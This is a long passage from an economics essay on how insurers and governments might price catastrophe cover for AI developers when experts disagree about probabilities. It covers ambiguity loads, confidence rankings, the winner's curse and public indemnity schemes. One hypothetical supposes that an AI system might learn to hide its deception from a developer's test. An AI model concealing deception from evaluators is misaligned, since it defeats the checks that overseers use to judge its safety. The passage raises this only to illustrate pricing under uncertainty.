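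The insurer therefore has to narrow the set of estimates, and an outsider cannot tell whether it did so because it knew more or because it was bolder. Experts face the same choice when they give ranges. A wider range is more likely to contain the truth but is less informative, so its width partly reflects what the expert values. An insurer that prices at the top of each expert's range may be loading for the expert's caution as well as its own.

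Bradley considers dropping models that fall below some standard of reliability, or that differ too much from the best one, but warns that any cut-off may be arbitrary. The smooth rule needs no cut-off because it can give doubtful estimates small weights. But the weights must be precise, and Hill doubts experts can always supply them. Suppose one panel studies the dam for a year and confidently gives each engineer a 50% chance of being right, while another panel knows nothing and says 50% only because the insurer insists on a number. The smooth rule sets the same premium, $121,700, in both cases.

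*Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) examines a version of the smooth rule in which the decision maker believes that enough data would reveal the true probability. That belief is reasonable for house fires, but for a catastrophe that might happen once, the data needed to correct a bad set of weights may never arrive.

### Matching confidence to the stakes

In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) proposes that people rely on a probability judgement only if they are confident enough in it for the stakes involved. His example is a regional governor who approves a factory because experts put the chance of its fumes reaching nearby farms at no more than 1 in 100,000. The governor then considers planting genetically modified maize on the same site. The experts' estimate for pollen reaching the farms is the same, but the possible harm and benefit are a thousand times larger,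 so the governor no longer trusts the estimate enough to act on it.

Suppose the governor is offered bets on an urn of a million balls. He knows for certain that at most 10,000 are red, and his advisers estimate that at most ten are. A small bet pays $10,000 if a blue ball is drawn and costs $1 million if a red one is. He relies on the advisers' estimate for this bet and values it at about $9,990 in the worst case. A large bet multiplies both amounts by a thousand. For this one he uses only what he knows for certain, so his worst case is a 1% chance of red, and he would pay $100,000 to avoid the bet.

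Hill's approach has two parts. The first is a ranking of nested sets of probabilities, which represents the decision maker's beliefs. The decision maker can be more confident that the truth lies in a larger set, but a larger set is less informative. The second is a rule that assigns a set to each level of stakes, which reflects how cautious the decision maker is.

Bradley turns this into a price for catastrophe cover. The insurer finds the smallest set that gives it the confidence it requires, calculates a price from every estimate in that set, and charges at least the highest:

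premium ≥ highest value in the set of (expected loss + ι × standard deviation)

The second term is the capital load, and ι sets its size. Bradley keeps the required confidence constant in this formula for simplicity, but allows it to rise with the stakes.

When there are data, ordinary statistics can provide the nested sets. In one of Hill's examples, the estimated probability that a reactor part will fail lies between 0.02% and 0.05% at the 95% confidence level, and between 0.005% and 0.065% at the 99% level. Before any charge for capital, a policy that pays $100 million if the part fails would cost $50,000 at the 95% level and $65,000 at the 99% level.

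### Three sets and three prices

For AI catastrophe, the sets have to come from judgement. The invented figures below are for policies that pay a fixed sum after a defined event. The insurer's best single estimate is 0.3% a year.

| Confidence | Estimates included | Range | Largest payout allowed | Premium per $1 million of cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Those with the best evidence | 0.2% to 0.4% | $10 million | $4,000 |
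| Medium | Also those with a detailed published argument | 0.1% to 1% | $1 billion | $10,000 |
| High | Also those of every other qualified expert | 0.01% to 10% | No maximum | $100,000 |

A $5 million policy costs $20,000, a $100 million policy costs $1 million and a $2 billion policy costs $200 million. The expert estimate of 10% has no effect on the first two prices, but it would determine all three under the worst-case rule.

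A customer who wanted $100 million of cover could try to buy ten $10 million policies for $400,000 in total, instead of one policy for $1 million. The insurer would lose the same amount in a disaster, so it should define the stakes as its total possible loss from the event across all its policies. The price also jumps from $40,000 for a $10 million policy to $110,000 for an $11 million one. Hill avoids such jumps by assuming that the sets widen gradually.

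More seriously, the ranking has no weights and so cannot provide an expected loss. The $100 million policy seems to include an ambiguity load of $700,000, because the best estimate implies an expected loss of only $300,000. But if the insurer gives the 10% estimate a 5% chance of being right and its best estimate a 95% chance, the expected loss is $785,000 and the load is only $215,000. If the 10% estimate has an 8% chance of being right, the expected loss is $1.08 million, more than the $1 million premium. An insurer using this approach should therefore also estimate the weighted average loss and treat it as a minimum price.

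### Who ranks the estimates

Hill wants experts to provide the ranking and the decision maker to choose how cautious to be. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, already publishes something close to a ranking. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) cites the panel's findings on the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. The panel's best estimate is 3°C. It has high confidence that the figure is likely to be between 2.5°C and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C.

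An insurer needs less than this, because only the highest estimate in each set affects the price. It could ask experts how confident they are that the yearly chance of a claim is below 0.4%, below 1% and below 10%. The experts would not have to agree on a best estimate or say how many times more confident they were in one answer than in another.

They would still have to agree about the evidence. Bradley distinguishes the balance of evidence, which determines a probability, from its weight, which determines how much confidence the probability deserves. Weight depends on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and perhaps on the variety of its sources. A sceptic might give the years without an AI catastrophe a lot of weight, while someone more worried who knows the same facts might give them almost none because AI systems were weaker then.

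Suppose the sceptic has medium confidence that the yearly chance is below 0.2%, and the worried expert has medium confidence only that it is below 5%. A $100 million policy would cost $200,000 on the first ranking and $5 million on the second. If the insurer always uses the higher figure, one extreme expert can again set the price. If it averages them, it has to weight the experts, which the ranking was supposed to avoid.

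Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, proposes a common scale for comparing different people's levels of confidence. This would help if the experts meant different things by "medium confidence", but not if they disagreed about whether the clean years were good evidence. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* applies the approach to insurance prices based on hurricane models, which can be tested against past storms. AI catastrophe has no such record, so an insurer would have to choose a ranking itself. It should do so before calculating the prices, because otherwise an underwriter could justify almost any premium by moving an expert from one set to another.

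### When the stakes are very high

The $2 billion policy costs 33 times the expected loss implied by the best estimate, and few customers would pay that. Hill's governor shows how the approach leads to such prices, since he ignores his advisers completely once he has enough to lose. He still knows for certain that no more than 1% of the balls are red. An AI insurer has no such upper limit, so if it insisted on certainty it would have to charge close to the full payout.

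The approach does not require this much caution. It implies that the set should not shrink as the stakes grow, but the insurer decides how quickly it widens. Bradley sees the choice as a compromise between a precise estimate and a decision that still works if the estimate is wrong, and he accepts that very wide sets produce prices that are not commercially viable. The approach therefore gives insurers a reason to charge a higher rate on a larger policy, but does not determine the rate.

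The insurer can also reduce the stakes by sharing the policy. If 200 insurers each took $10 million of the $2 billion policy, each could use the smallest set of estimates, and the total premium would be $8 million instead of $200 million. Nuclear insurers shared their risks in much this way. The 10% estimate is still just as likely to be right, but each insurer could afford to be wrong about leaving it out, provided that none of them has many other policies that would pay out in the same disaster.

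Bradley gives a similar example for reinsurance. An insurer who takes three loss models seriously needs another $7 million of capital to cover its rarest losses, while a reinsurer who trusts only one of the models needs $5 million. Both can gain if the reinsurer takes over those losses. He thinks the public sector may have to take on some of the risk for the most ambiguous catastrophes.

A customer with even more to lose may also accept a high price. By the same reasoning, a developer that would be ruined by a $100 million claim should consider the widest set, and might pay up to $10 million for cover that costs $1 million. This assumes that the developer would otherwise pay the claim. A developer that expected to go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid would have less reason to buy.

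### Causes nobody has modelled

Even the widest set contains only estimates that somebody has made. Bradley notes that hurricane models leave out influences that may matter, such as pollution, and that measures of the hazard omit how long floodwater stays and how fast it flows. For AI, the missing cause might be a kind of accident that no forecaster has imagined.

A missing cause and a faulty model require different allowances. A missing cause can only raise the chance of a claim. If the known causes have a combined probability of 0.3% and the insurer allows another 0.1% for causes it has missed, the expected loss on a $100 million policy rises from $300,000 to about $400,000. A faulty model could overstate or understate the chance of a claim. If the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that all its models are wrong, and that the probability of a claim would then be 2% rather than 0.3%, the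 expected loss is $470,000. Both increases belong in the expected loss, not the ambiguity load.

An averse insurer might go further. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, combine dislike of ambiguity between models with concern that the models themselves are wrong. A simpler method, which Hill mentions as popular in statistics, is to trust the model except for a small share ε and to allow any probability at all for that share. The highest probability in the resulting set is:

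highest p = (1 − ε) × (model's p) + ε

For a model that gives 0.3%, an ε of 0.1% raises the worst-case premium on the $100 million policy from $300,000 to about $400,000. An ε of 1% raises it to $1.3 million, and 5% raises it to $5.3 million. Larger values of ε produce wider sets, so Hill's ranking can use a larger ε for higher stakes. But for a rare catastrophe, even a small ε can affect the premium more than the model does. At 1%, more than three quarters of the premium comes from the assumption that a claim is certain whenever the model fails.

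There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate ε. An insurer could get a rough starting point from how often its past large losses came from causes it had not priced, such as terrorism before 2001 or pandemic lockdowns, although this is weak evidence about AI in particular. If the policy covers only named causes, the insurer needs no allowance for unnamed ones, because the customer bears that risk. The insurer still needs an allowance for being wrong about the named causes.

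## Whether a load for disagreement is principled or arbitrary

Every method of loading for ambiguity requires the insurer to choose a number, such as α, k or a level of confidence. A customer could fairly ask why the insurer should not choose the value that makes the load zero, and many economists would agree that the load should be zero.

### The case for charging nothing

The argument against the load has two premises and a conclusion:

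1. A coherent insurer has one probability for each event.
2. For a single contract, only that probability matters to the price.
3. Disagreement that leaves the probability unchanged should therefore leave the price unchanged.

Support for a single probability comes from Leonard Savage's 1954 proof that anyone whose choices satisfy a short list of axioms behaves as if they assigned one probability to each event and maximised expected utility. The axioms include completeness, which requires that a person can rank any two options, and the sure-thing principle, which many of Ellsberg's players violated. The premise about single contracts follows from expected utility theory, which gives no load for disagreement when the loss is all-or-nothing, as with the warranty on machines that would all fail together.

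An insurer might justify the load by saying that it simply dislikes ambiguity, as some people dislike risk. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, argue that anyone who calls this dislike rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would consider absurd, such as avoiding information and being swayed by irrelevant sunk costs.

A hypothetical AI insurance policy shows how aversion to information can arise. The policy pays $100 million if a system causes a defined disaster, and two experts both put the chance at 1%. The developer is about to test the system for deception, and both experts think the test is equally likely to find signs of it or not. The first expert thinks a clean result would cut the risk to 0.1% and signs of deception would raise it to 1.9%. The second expects the opposite, because a clean result would mean the system had learned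 to hide its deception, while signs of deception would show that the developer can catch it.

Before the test, an insurer that prices on the worst estimate charges $1 million. Afterward it will charge $1.9 million, because one expert will estimate the risk at 1.9% whatever the result. If the customer will pay only $1.5 million, the insurer can make an expected profit of $500,000 by selling now, but will refuse to sell once it has seen the result. It would therefore pay up to $500,000 to avoid seeing the result, even though the information is free. An insurer that averages the experts' estimates would charge $1 million both before and after the test.

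The insurer could avoid this problem by deciding in advance to charge $1 million whatever the test found. But without such a plan, a second insurer with the same experts and test result would charge $1.9 million. The price would then depend on the insurer's past plans, which have no bearing on the chance of a claim. This is similar to the mistake of letting sunk costs affect a decision.

### Replies to the case

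Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that refusing information can be a sensible trade-off. The insurer in the example would gladly see the test result if it could first commit to the $1 million price. It avoids the result only because it knows it will change its mind.

Theorists disagree about whether to give up dynamic consistency, which means carrying out one's earlier plans, or consequentialism, which means judging options only by what can still happen. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism* (2020) lists theorists on both sides. It mentions that in health care, policy makers may care about how they reach a decision as well as about the outcome. That seems less relevant to an insurance price, since the customer has little reason to care what the insurer had planned to charge.

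In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) dispute the premise that a rational person needs a single probability. They imagine a university talk called "Cydophines and Abordites" and ask how likely it is that all cydophines are abordites. Someone who knows neither word might say 50%. But cydophines could be a kind of abordite, abordites could be a kind of cydophine, or the two could be separate or partly overlap. Giving these four possibilities equal chances makes the answer 25%. Gilboa and colleagues think it irrational to pick any such number and act as if it were the probability.

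These economists regard Savage's axioms as rules of consistency, comparable to the moral rule of treating equals equally, which a person could satisfy by being cruel to everyone. *Rationality of Belief* describes a student who is certain that he is a brilliant economist. When he fails his exams, he concludes that his professors are not clever enough to understand him. He may satisfy every axiom and still be delusional. A rational belief should also fit the evidence, and sometimes the evidence is too weak to support any precise probability.

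Gilboa and colleagues suggest two ways to act when no probability can be justified. In their example, a health official must decide whether to add a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and cause others, with unknown probabilities. The official can follow a default, such as common medical practice, or choose the option with the best worst case. Gilboa and colleagues admit that neither approach is perfectly rational, because defaults favour the status quo and worst-case reasoning violates the sure-thing principle.

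An insurer's default is to decline the policy, and its cautious option is to price on the worst estimate. Neither gives a load of 25%. An insurer that invents a range of estimates is open to the same objection of arbitrariness as one that invents a single probability.

Another part of Gilboa and colleagues' argument is weaker for insurers than for people betting on Ellsberg's two urns. They point out that someone who bets on one urn never learns what the other would have produced. A theorist has to use events the bettor will never observe, such as "black from one urn and red from the other", to show that the bettor violates the sure-thing principle. But an insurer can cover a well-understood fire risk and a disputed AI risk in the same year, and will see whether each produces a claim.

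These replies show that an ambiguity load can be reasonable, but the insurer needs a more specific defence to justify the size of the load.

### Shared error ties up capital

An insurer can accept the argument against a load on a single contract and still charge one, because it has other policies. If the same mistaken probability affects many of them, total claims vary more and the insurer needs more capital. In the example of 1,000 homes, the extra capital cost 7% of the expected loss. The load should equal that cost, which the insurer can calculate from its book and its cost of capital.

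This defence does not apply to a single all-or-nothing policy unrelated to the rest of the book. Nor does it apply to any part of the shared risk that a reinsurer takes, although the reinsurer may then have the same reason to charge a load.

Hogarth and Kunreuther mention taxes as another cost of variable claims. US tax rates at the time rose with a company's taxable income up to $100,000 and were flat above that, so a company with unsteady profits could pay more tax than one with steady profits and the same average. This could matter to a very small insurer, but not to one with enough capital to cover catastrophes.

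### Someone else may know more

*Winner's Curse* (Smith, 2019) gives actuaries a pricing problem. An insurer's model puts the cost of covering a customer's car at €500, including expenses, taxes and capital, but the customer is also asking other insurers for quotes. If she picks the cheapest, the insurer will tend to win her business when its model has underestimated the cost.

Suppose the true cost is €500 and each insurer's model is equally likely to estimate it at €250 or €750. A lone insurer that charged its estimate would break even on average. If two insurers with independent estimates compete, the lower estimate wins. It is €250 three times in four, so the winning estimate averages €375. For the winner to break even on average, each insurer would have to multiply its estimate by 500/375, or about 1.33. The multiplier rises with the number of bidders and the size of their errors.

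| Insurers bidding | Estimates are 0.5 or 1.5 times the true cost | Estimates are 0.1 or 1.9 times the true cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 1.88 | 6.40 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 9.83 |

Mumpower (1991), in *Risk, Ambiguity, Insurance, and the Winner's Curse*, applied this idea to ambiguous risks. The load it supports can be far larger than 25%, but it depends on disagreement among the bidding insurers, not among the experts they consult. If every insurer averages the four AI estimates, which run from 0.01% to 10%, they may all be wrong, but the winner is no more likely to be wrong than the losers, so the winner's curse justifies no load. If they weight the experts differently, the lowest bidder will probably be the one that gave the least weight to the 10% estimate, so the winner's curse does justify a load.

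This defence also does not apply when only one insurer will quote, or when all the insurers share the risk at a common price. Many insurers are excluding AI catastrophe risk, so there may be few serious bidders.

Insurers and their regulators worry about the curse in ordinary markets. After ten years of falling prices in London, David Rule of the Bank of England warned firms to avoid "the winner's curse of underpricing", according to Insurance Journal's *Stop Cutting Prices, Bank of England Warns Insurers* (2016). According to Super Review, Colin Yellowlees, a pricing actuary at Reinsurance Group of America, said that when employers buy group insurance by tender, the lowest of the insurers' best estimates would be well below the average cost of claims.

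Experiments suggest that bidders make larger mistakes when they are less sure what they are bidding for. Bazerman and Samuelson, in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, found that the degree of uncertainty affected both how often the winner's curse occurred and how large it was. But bidders may behave differently when the uncertainty is about a probability. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) compared auctions of prizes with an uncertain value to equivalent auctions with an uncertain chance of winning the prize. People tended to bid more than their own information justified when the value was uncertain, but when the probability was uncertain they tended to bid even less than the theory recommends to avoid the curse. If insurers are similarly cautious about disputed probabilities, their quotes may already include enough protection, and a separate load for the curse would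 be too much.

The developer may also know more about the risk than the insurer, which causes adverse selection. The insurer should then raise its estimate of the expected loss to match the developers likely to buy, or refuse the risk if no price works. This reason for charging more does not apply if the insurer can inspect the developer's systems, or if the developer knows no more about the danger than outsiders do.

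### Thin evidence as a reason in itself

Suppose an insurer has the same best estimate for hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Pakistan, but much better evidence about the hurricanes. Bradley argues that it should set a higher minimum price for the earthquake policy. But competition usually sets the market price, so the insurer mainly decides whether to sell at that price. If both policies sell for the same amount and the insurer has little exposure to either hazard, it should prefer to sell the hurricane policy.

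The defence fits the common feeling that a well-supported estimate of 1% and a guess of 1% should be treated differently. But it does not determine how large the load should be, because the insurer chooses how much confidence it wants.

It is also unclear what the load would pay for. If the insurer suspects that its average is too low, it should raise the average, which increases the expected loss. If it thinks the average is right but could not survive being wrong, it should hold more capital and charge for that. Once it has done both, any further load seems to reflect only a preference for well-understood risks. Bradley and Gilboa and colleagues could reply that the insurer may have no average it can defend, and so nothing to correct. That fairly describes some AI risks, and it is the best argument for adding a load out of caution alone.

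A guess of 1% could be too high as well as too low, so there is no more evidence for the insurer's view than for the customer's. The insurer leans towards the high estimates because it loses money if they are right, and a customer who feared overpaying could lean towards the low ones with the same justification. Caution may be a good reason for an insurer to refuse a low price, but it does not show that the customer's risk is greater.

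The load should fall as the evidence improves. Bradley notes that research may raise the estimated probability, but that greater confidence in the estimate would partly offset the resulting price increase.

### Managers who fear blame

Managers may also load because a large loss on an unfamiliar risk would be hard to defend. Actuaries have to justify their prices to underwriters, who answer to other executives. Hogarth and Kunreuther suggest that actuaries follow an "acceptability heuristic", a habit of recommending what their colleagues will accept. That fits the experiments in which people avoided ambiguity more when they were under scrutiny. Managers' careers could also suffer if the company failed.

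Fear of blame explains the load better than it justifies it. It gives a manager a personal reason to charge more, but the customer gets nothing for the extra money, and the owners may lose profitable business. Managers are also more likely to be blamed for a claim on a cheap policy than for the profit lost by not selling one, because the claim is easier to see. The load could be as large as colleagues will tolerate, and it should shrink if the company takes responsibility for the decision in advance, for example by adopting a written pricing rule.

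The need to justify a price can still be useful. If an underwriter can show a sceptical colleague that the policy would require $5 million of extra capital, the cost of that capital is a reason for a load, even if nobody would ever blame the underwriter. If the underwriter can say only that the company would look foolish after a loss, the load is supported only by the fear of blame.

The costs of bankruptcy are a partial exception. If bankruptcy would destroy a company's relationships or the value of its trained staff, the owners also have reason to avoid it. But a survival constraint already limits the risk of bankruptcy, and the capital load already charges for that risk.

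### Charging for the same doubt three times

A company can have a good reason for a load and still overcharge by applying it more than once. Suppose a policy pays $100 million and the average estimate of the chance of a claim is 1%, so the expected loss is $1 million. The company thinks a 25% load is right, making the price $1.25 million before expenses and capital. A reinsurer will pay 80% of any claim.

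The actuary adds the 25% and passes on $1.25 million as the expected loss. The reinsurer takes 80% of that, $1 million, adds its own 25% and charges $1.25 million. The insurer keeps the other $250,000 of expected loss, so its total cost appears to be $1.5 million. The underwriter, who thinks nobody has yet allowed for ambiguity, adds 25% and quotes $1.875 million. The total load is 87.5%, although each person thinks it is 25%.

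Kunreuther and colleagues also warn that underwriters in this chain may feel more justified in avoiding ambiguity if they know that reinsurers avoid it. They propose that everyone record their own adjustment, which would reveal the problem here because the underwriter would see two loads before adding a third.

A premium can legitimately include more than one load if each covers something different. The insurer and the reinsurer each put their own capital at risk, so each can charge for its own share. A correction for the winner's curse raises an expected loss estimate that is too low, while a capital load pays for the capital needed to survive a bad year, so a policy may need both. But an insurer charges for the same doubt three times if it gives a pessimistic expert extra weight out of caution, sets its capital by that expert's estimate and then adds 25% for disagreement.

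### Five tests of a load

These problems suggest five tests. An insurer with a principled load should be able to:

- state the reason for the load;
- get the same load if it accidentally counts an expert twice;
- show how the load would shrink as evidence accumulates;
- show that nobody has already charged for the same uncertainty;
- give its data and rule to another analyst, who would reach the same figure.

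The table applies the tests to a flat 25% multiplier, capital set by the ambiguity attitude α, and pricing on the worst estimate.

| Test | Flat 25% | α-based capital | Worst estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | None beyond habit | Survival, but α is a preference | Caution, without limit |
| Expert counted twice | Load changes with the average | Required capital stays the same | Price stays the same |
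| More evidence | Percentage stays the same | Falls if the extreme models change | Falls if the highest estimate changes |
| Charging once | Easy to repeat unnoticed | Yes, if nobody adds a multiplier | Yes, if nobody adds a multiplier |
| Another analyst | Agrees only if told to use 25% | Needs α, the models and the book | Needs the list of estimates |

Counting an expert twice distorts prices mainly by shifting the average. When two forecasters copied the lowest of the four AI estimates, the average fell from 2.78% to 1.86%. On a $100 million policy, that cuts a 25% load from $694,000 to $464,000. The worst-case price stays at $10 million, but the load within it rises from $7.2 million to $8.1 million because the average is lower. Grouping experts by source before averaging prevents both changes. However, one new expert with an extreme view can still change the worst-case price, or capital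 at a high α.

Reassuring evidence can also increase the worst-case load. With two equally credible engineers, the worst-case price of the dam policy was $150,000, including a load of $50,000. If 100 similar dams then go a year without a failure, the chance that the pessimist is right falls from 50% to about 27%, and the expected loss falls from $100,000 to about $77,000. The worst-case price is still $150,000, so the load rises to about $73,000.

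Even a sound capital load may not shrink with each new piece of evidence. For the 1,000 homes, disagreement between the two firms raised the capital the insurer needed from 22 claims to 31. If new evidence cuts the weight on the higher forecast, 2%, from 50% to 10%, the insurer needs enough capital for 28 claims, while a known risk with the new average of 0.65% would require enough for only 14. The load has therefore grown from nine claims to 14. It nearly disappears only when the weight on the higher forecast falls to about 1 in 200. The insurer should therefore look at how the load behaves over a long period of learning, and expect some evidence, such as an accident that nobody's model allowed for, to increase it.

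An analyst who did not know that the company adds 25% would have no way to derive that figure, although the flat multiplier looks like the easiest rule to reproduce. The multiplier also implies different attitudes to ambiguity for different policies. In the hurricane examples of Dietz and Niehörster, adding 25% to the frequency-blended premium gives the same price as an α of about 0.7 in Florida and about 0.45 in Dominica. An insurer that used the multiplier for both would be less cautious about the homes in Dominica, where the models disagree more.

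Capital set by α is less arbitrary because the insurer can connect it to the risk of ruin. But only part of the resulting load depends on α. For the 1,000 homes, an α of 1 added only one claim to the capital that averaging the forecasts already required, whereas in Florida it made the premium 38% higher than frequency blending did. The insurer can use its book of policies and its survival constraint to justify the cost of the capital that the averaged forecast requires. The further 38% reflects the insurer's own caution, and another insurer with the same evidence could reasonably charge less.

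## Whether a government premium should carry the load

A state agency could agree to pay the claims against an AI developer in return for a yearly fee. Most of the reasons private insurers charge an ambiguity load would not apply to that fee. The government can tax or borrow after a disaster, so the agency does not need to hold shareholders' capital in reserve, or hold more of it when experts disagree. As the only seller, it does not face the winner's curse. If every developer must take part, a high fee cannot drive away the safest ones and leave the agency with the riskier ones.

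Officials may still dislike ambiguity. Loïc Berger and Valentina Bosetti tested policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference and found that they generally avoided unknown probabilities (*Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, 2020). As with the actuaries in Berlin, the aversion seemed to be a preference, not a mistake. This suggests that officials might add a load if left to themselves, but it gives a developer no reason to pay one. Taxpayers would bear the loss, so it is better to ask what they should receive for taking the risk.

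### Spreading a loss over many taxpayers

Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that they should receive almost nothing beyond the expected loss. Suppose n identical taxpayers share a risk X that averages zero. Hochrainer and Pflug (2009), in *Natural Disaster Risk Bearing Ability of Governments*, write the amount each would pay to avoid their share as:

π = a − U⁻¹(E[U(a + X/n)])

Here a is a taxpayer's income, U gives the utility of an income, and U⁻¹ turns utility back into money. Doubling the number of taxpayers halves each share and cuts π to about a quarter, so the total, n × π, also halves, and it tends to zero as n grows. *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* quotes Arrow and Lind's explanation that the result comes from spreading a risk over many people, not from owning many projects. The result could therefore apply to a government that covers a single AI developer.

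The table tests this on a promise with an agreed 1% chance of a claim. It assumes 100 million taxpayers, each with an income of $50,000 a year, and a utility of −1/income, which implies moderate risk aversion.

| Government's bill | Bill per taxpayer | Average cost per taxpayer | Certain cost that is just as bad | Risk charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 | $1 | $1.002 | 0.2% |
| $100 billion | $1,000 | $10 | $10.20 | 2% |
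| $1 trillion | $10,000 | $100 | $125 | 25% |
| $3 trillion | $30,000 | $300 | $739 | 146% |

None of these charges is an ambiguity load, since they would be the same if half the experts said 0.1% and half said 1.9%.

Taxpayers who dislike ambiguity might want a higher premium, and whether sharing the risk among them lowers the load depends on the form their dislike takes. For the $10 million dam policy, engineers are split between loss probabilities of 0.5% and 1.5%. One insurer using the smooth rule with k = $50,000 adds a load of 22%. If 100 people with the same k each take a hundredth of the policy, the load falls to 0.25%. If they all price on the worst estimate instead, the load is 50% however many people share the policy.

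### When the disaster is large or brings a slump

Arrow and Lind's result holds only if each taxpayer's share of the loss is small. Hochrainer and Pflug compare the 2002 floods in Germany, which caused about €9.2 billion of direct losses, with Hurricane Mitch, which did $2 billion of damage in Honduras. Germany raised more than enough money, mainly from taxes. In Honduras the smaller loss came to about $320 a person, and more than half the population lived below the poverty line.

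They also describe a case in which the charge does not vanish even for small shares. A government builds its most useful roads first, so losing the last road it built should do little harm. But a disaster destroys roads at random and may cut the one that every journey depends on. A dollar of damage then reduces welfare by more than a dollar of new building raises it. This puts a kink in the utility function. Near a kink, the charge on each share shrinks only in proportion to the share's size, so the total charge stays the same.

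The theorem also requires the loss to be independent of taxpayers' other income. Suppose the AI disaster behind the $100 billion bill also cuts everyone's income by 20%, from $50,000 to $40,000. Losing a dollar then hurts about 1.56 times as much. For each taxpayer, a 1% chance of a $1,000 bill would be as bad as a certain loss of about $16, up from $10.20 without the income drop. More taxpayers would make each bill smaller, but the charge for risk would never fall below about 55% of the expected loss.

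A slump after an AI disaster is plausible. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that the September 2001 attacks cost about $150 billion in 2026 dollars. Deaths and property damage accounted for only $56 billion, and much of the rest came from consumers' fear. They warn that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output, perhaps 3% of the US economy over five years. If everyone's income fell by 3%, the charge would be about 6%, far less than 55%. It would be higher if the losses fell heavily on some people, as they usually do in a recession.

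Foldes and Rees, in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, add that even when a disaster is unrelated to income, paying for it by raising the income tax rate makes each person's share of the bill depend on what they earn. The theorem also fails for any effect that does not shrink per person as the population grows. Sharing a $100 billion bill among more people reduces each person's share, but an engineered epidemic is no less dangerous to each person in a bigger country. Foldes and Rees conclude that the theorem applies only in very restricted circumstances. Baumstark and Gollier, who credit it with a crucial role in public policy around the world, likewise limit it to risks independent of the economy.

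### Pricing the risk as a market would

The opposing view is that a government should charge what private investors would. Lucas and Phaup (2010), in *The Cost of Risk to the Government and Its Implications*, imagine a government that borrows $100 at 5% to buy shares. The shares are equally likely to lose 2% in a recession or gain 20% in a boom, so the expected return is 9%. On average, the government seems to gain $4 for free. But in a recession it is $7 short, and taxpayers must cover the shortfall when they can least afford it. A private investor could make the same trade and would regard the $4 as payment for the risk. Lucas later disputed Arrow and Lind directly, arguing that governments should use market rates.

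The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed US laws, follows this reasoning in its fair-value estimates. The standard federal method for loans and guarantees discounts expected payments at the interest rate on Treasury debt. A fair-value estimate also includes what investors would charge for market risk, the risk of losing money when the whole economy does badly. Suppose investors would want $1.5 billion a year to take on the $100 billion promise, and the government charges the expected loss of $1 billion. Under the standard method, the government would break even, while a fair-value estimate would show a $500 million subsidy to the developer.

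Catastrophe cover has no obvious market price, so Lucas and Phaup suggest finding traded investments that gain and lose in the same circumstances. This method captures only market risk, and they cite evidence that share prices include little or no charge for risks that investors can diversify away. The premium for a disaster unrelated to the economy would therefore include almost no charge for risk, as Arrow and Lind also conclude.

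An agency that copied the pricing of catastrophe bonds would charge about 2.7 times the expected loss, and much of that would pay for capital that a government does not need. The fair-value argument supports a charge for losses that occur in bad times, but not a further charge for disagreement among experts.

The government can record the full cost without collecting it in premiums. Lucas and Phaup point out that budgets show costs but not benefits, so Congress could see a $500 million subsidy in the accounts and still decide the cover was worth it.

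### What public schemes have charged

The US government had almost no accident record when it began to indemnify nuclear reactors in 1957. It charged a yearly fee of $30 per megawatt of thermal capacity for an indemnity of up to $500 million, so a 3,000-megawatt reactor would pay $90,000 a year. If every serious accident used up the whole indemnity, the later official estimate of one accident in 20,000 reactor-years would give an expected loss of $25,000 a year, and the fee would be 3.6 times that. With the private insurers' implied estimate of one in 400, the expected loss would be $1.25 million and the fee would cover 7% of it. The fee could look like a generous load or a large subsidy, depending on the estimate, and its designers had not based it on either one.

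The formula also did little to encourage safety. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that operators could lower the fee only by designing a less powerful plant.

The US government reinsures terrorism losses without estimating their probability. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, as amended, it pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible and charges nothing in advance. For all but the largest attacks, it must then recover 140% of its payments through a surcharge on commercial policies. The extra 40% is not an ambiguity load, because the government charges it after the losses are known. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made insurers less careful.

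The National Flood Insurance Program does try to charge according to risk, and it has far more data than the other two schemes. It has still struggled to raise enough money, and Congress cancelled $16 billion of its debt in 2017. Any margin for uncertainty in its rates was too small to prevent the shortfall. The nuclear and terrorism charges contain no explicit ambiguity load, so neither is a precedent for one in an AI scheme.

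### What the fee does to a developer

A government may want the fee to change behaviour as well as to pay claims. A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the harm that an activity imposes on others. Trout's 2024 proposal would levy such a charge on developers for each training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. A government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities.

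Developers would want to understate the danger, so Trout suggests a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and they earn a bonus if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if the group predicted that 20% of respondents would put the risk above 1%, and 30% do, those 30% earn the bonus. The agency could also ignore a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee. The method rewards honesty, but honest experts can still be wrong. The proposal also leaves open how to combine their answers, a choice that changed the expected loss almost ninefold for the four AI experts.

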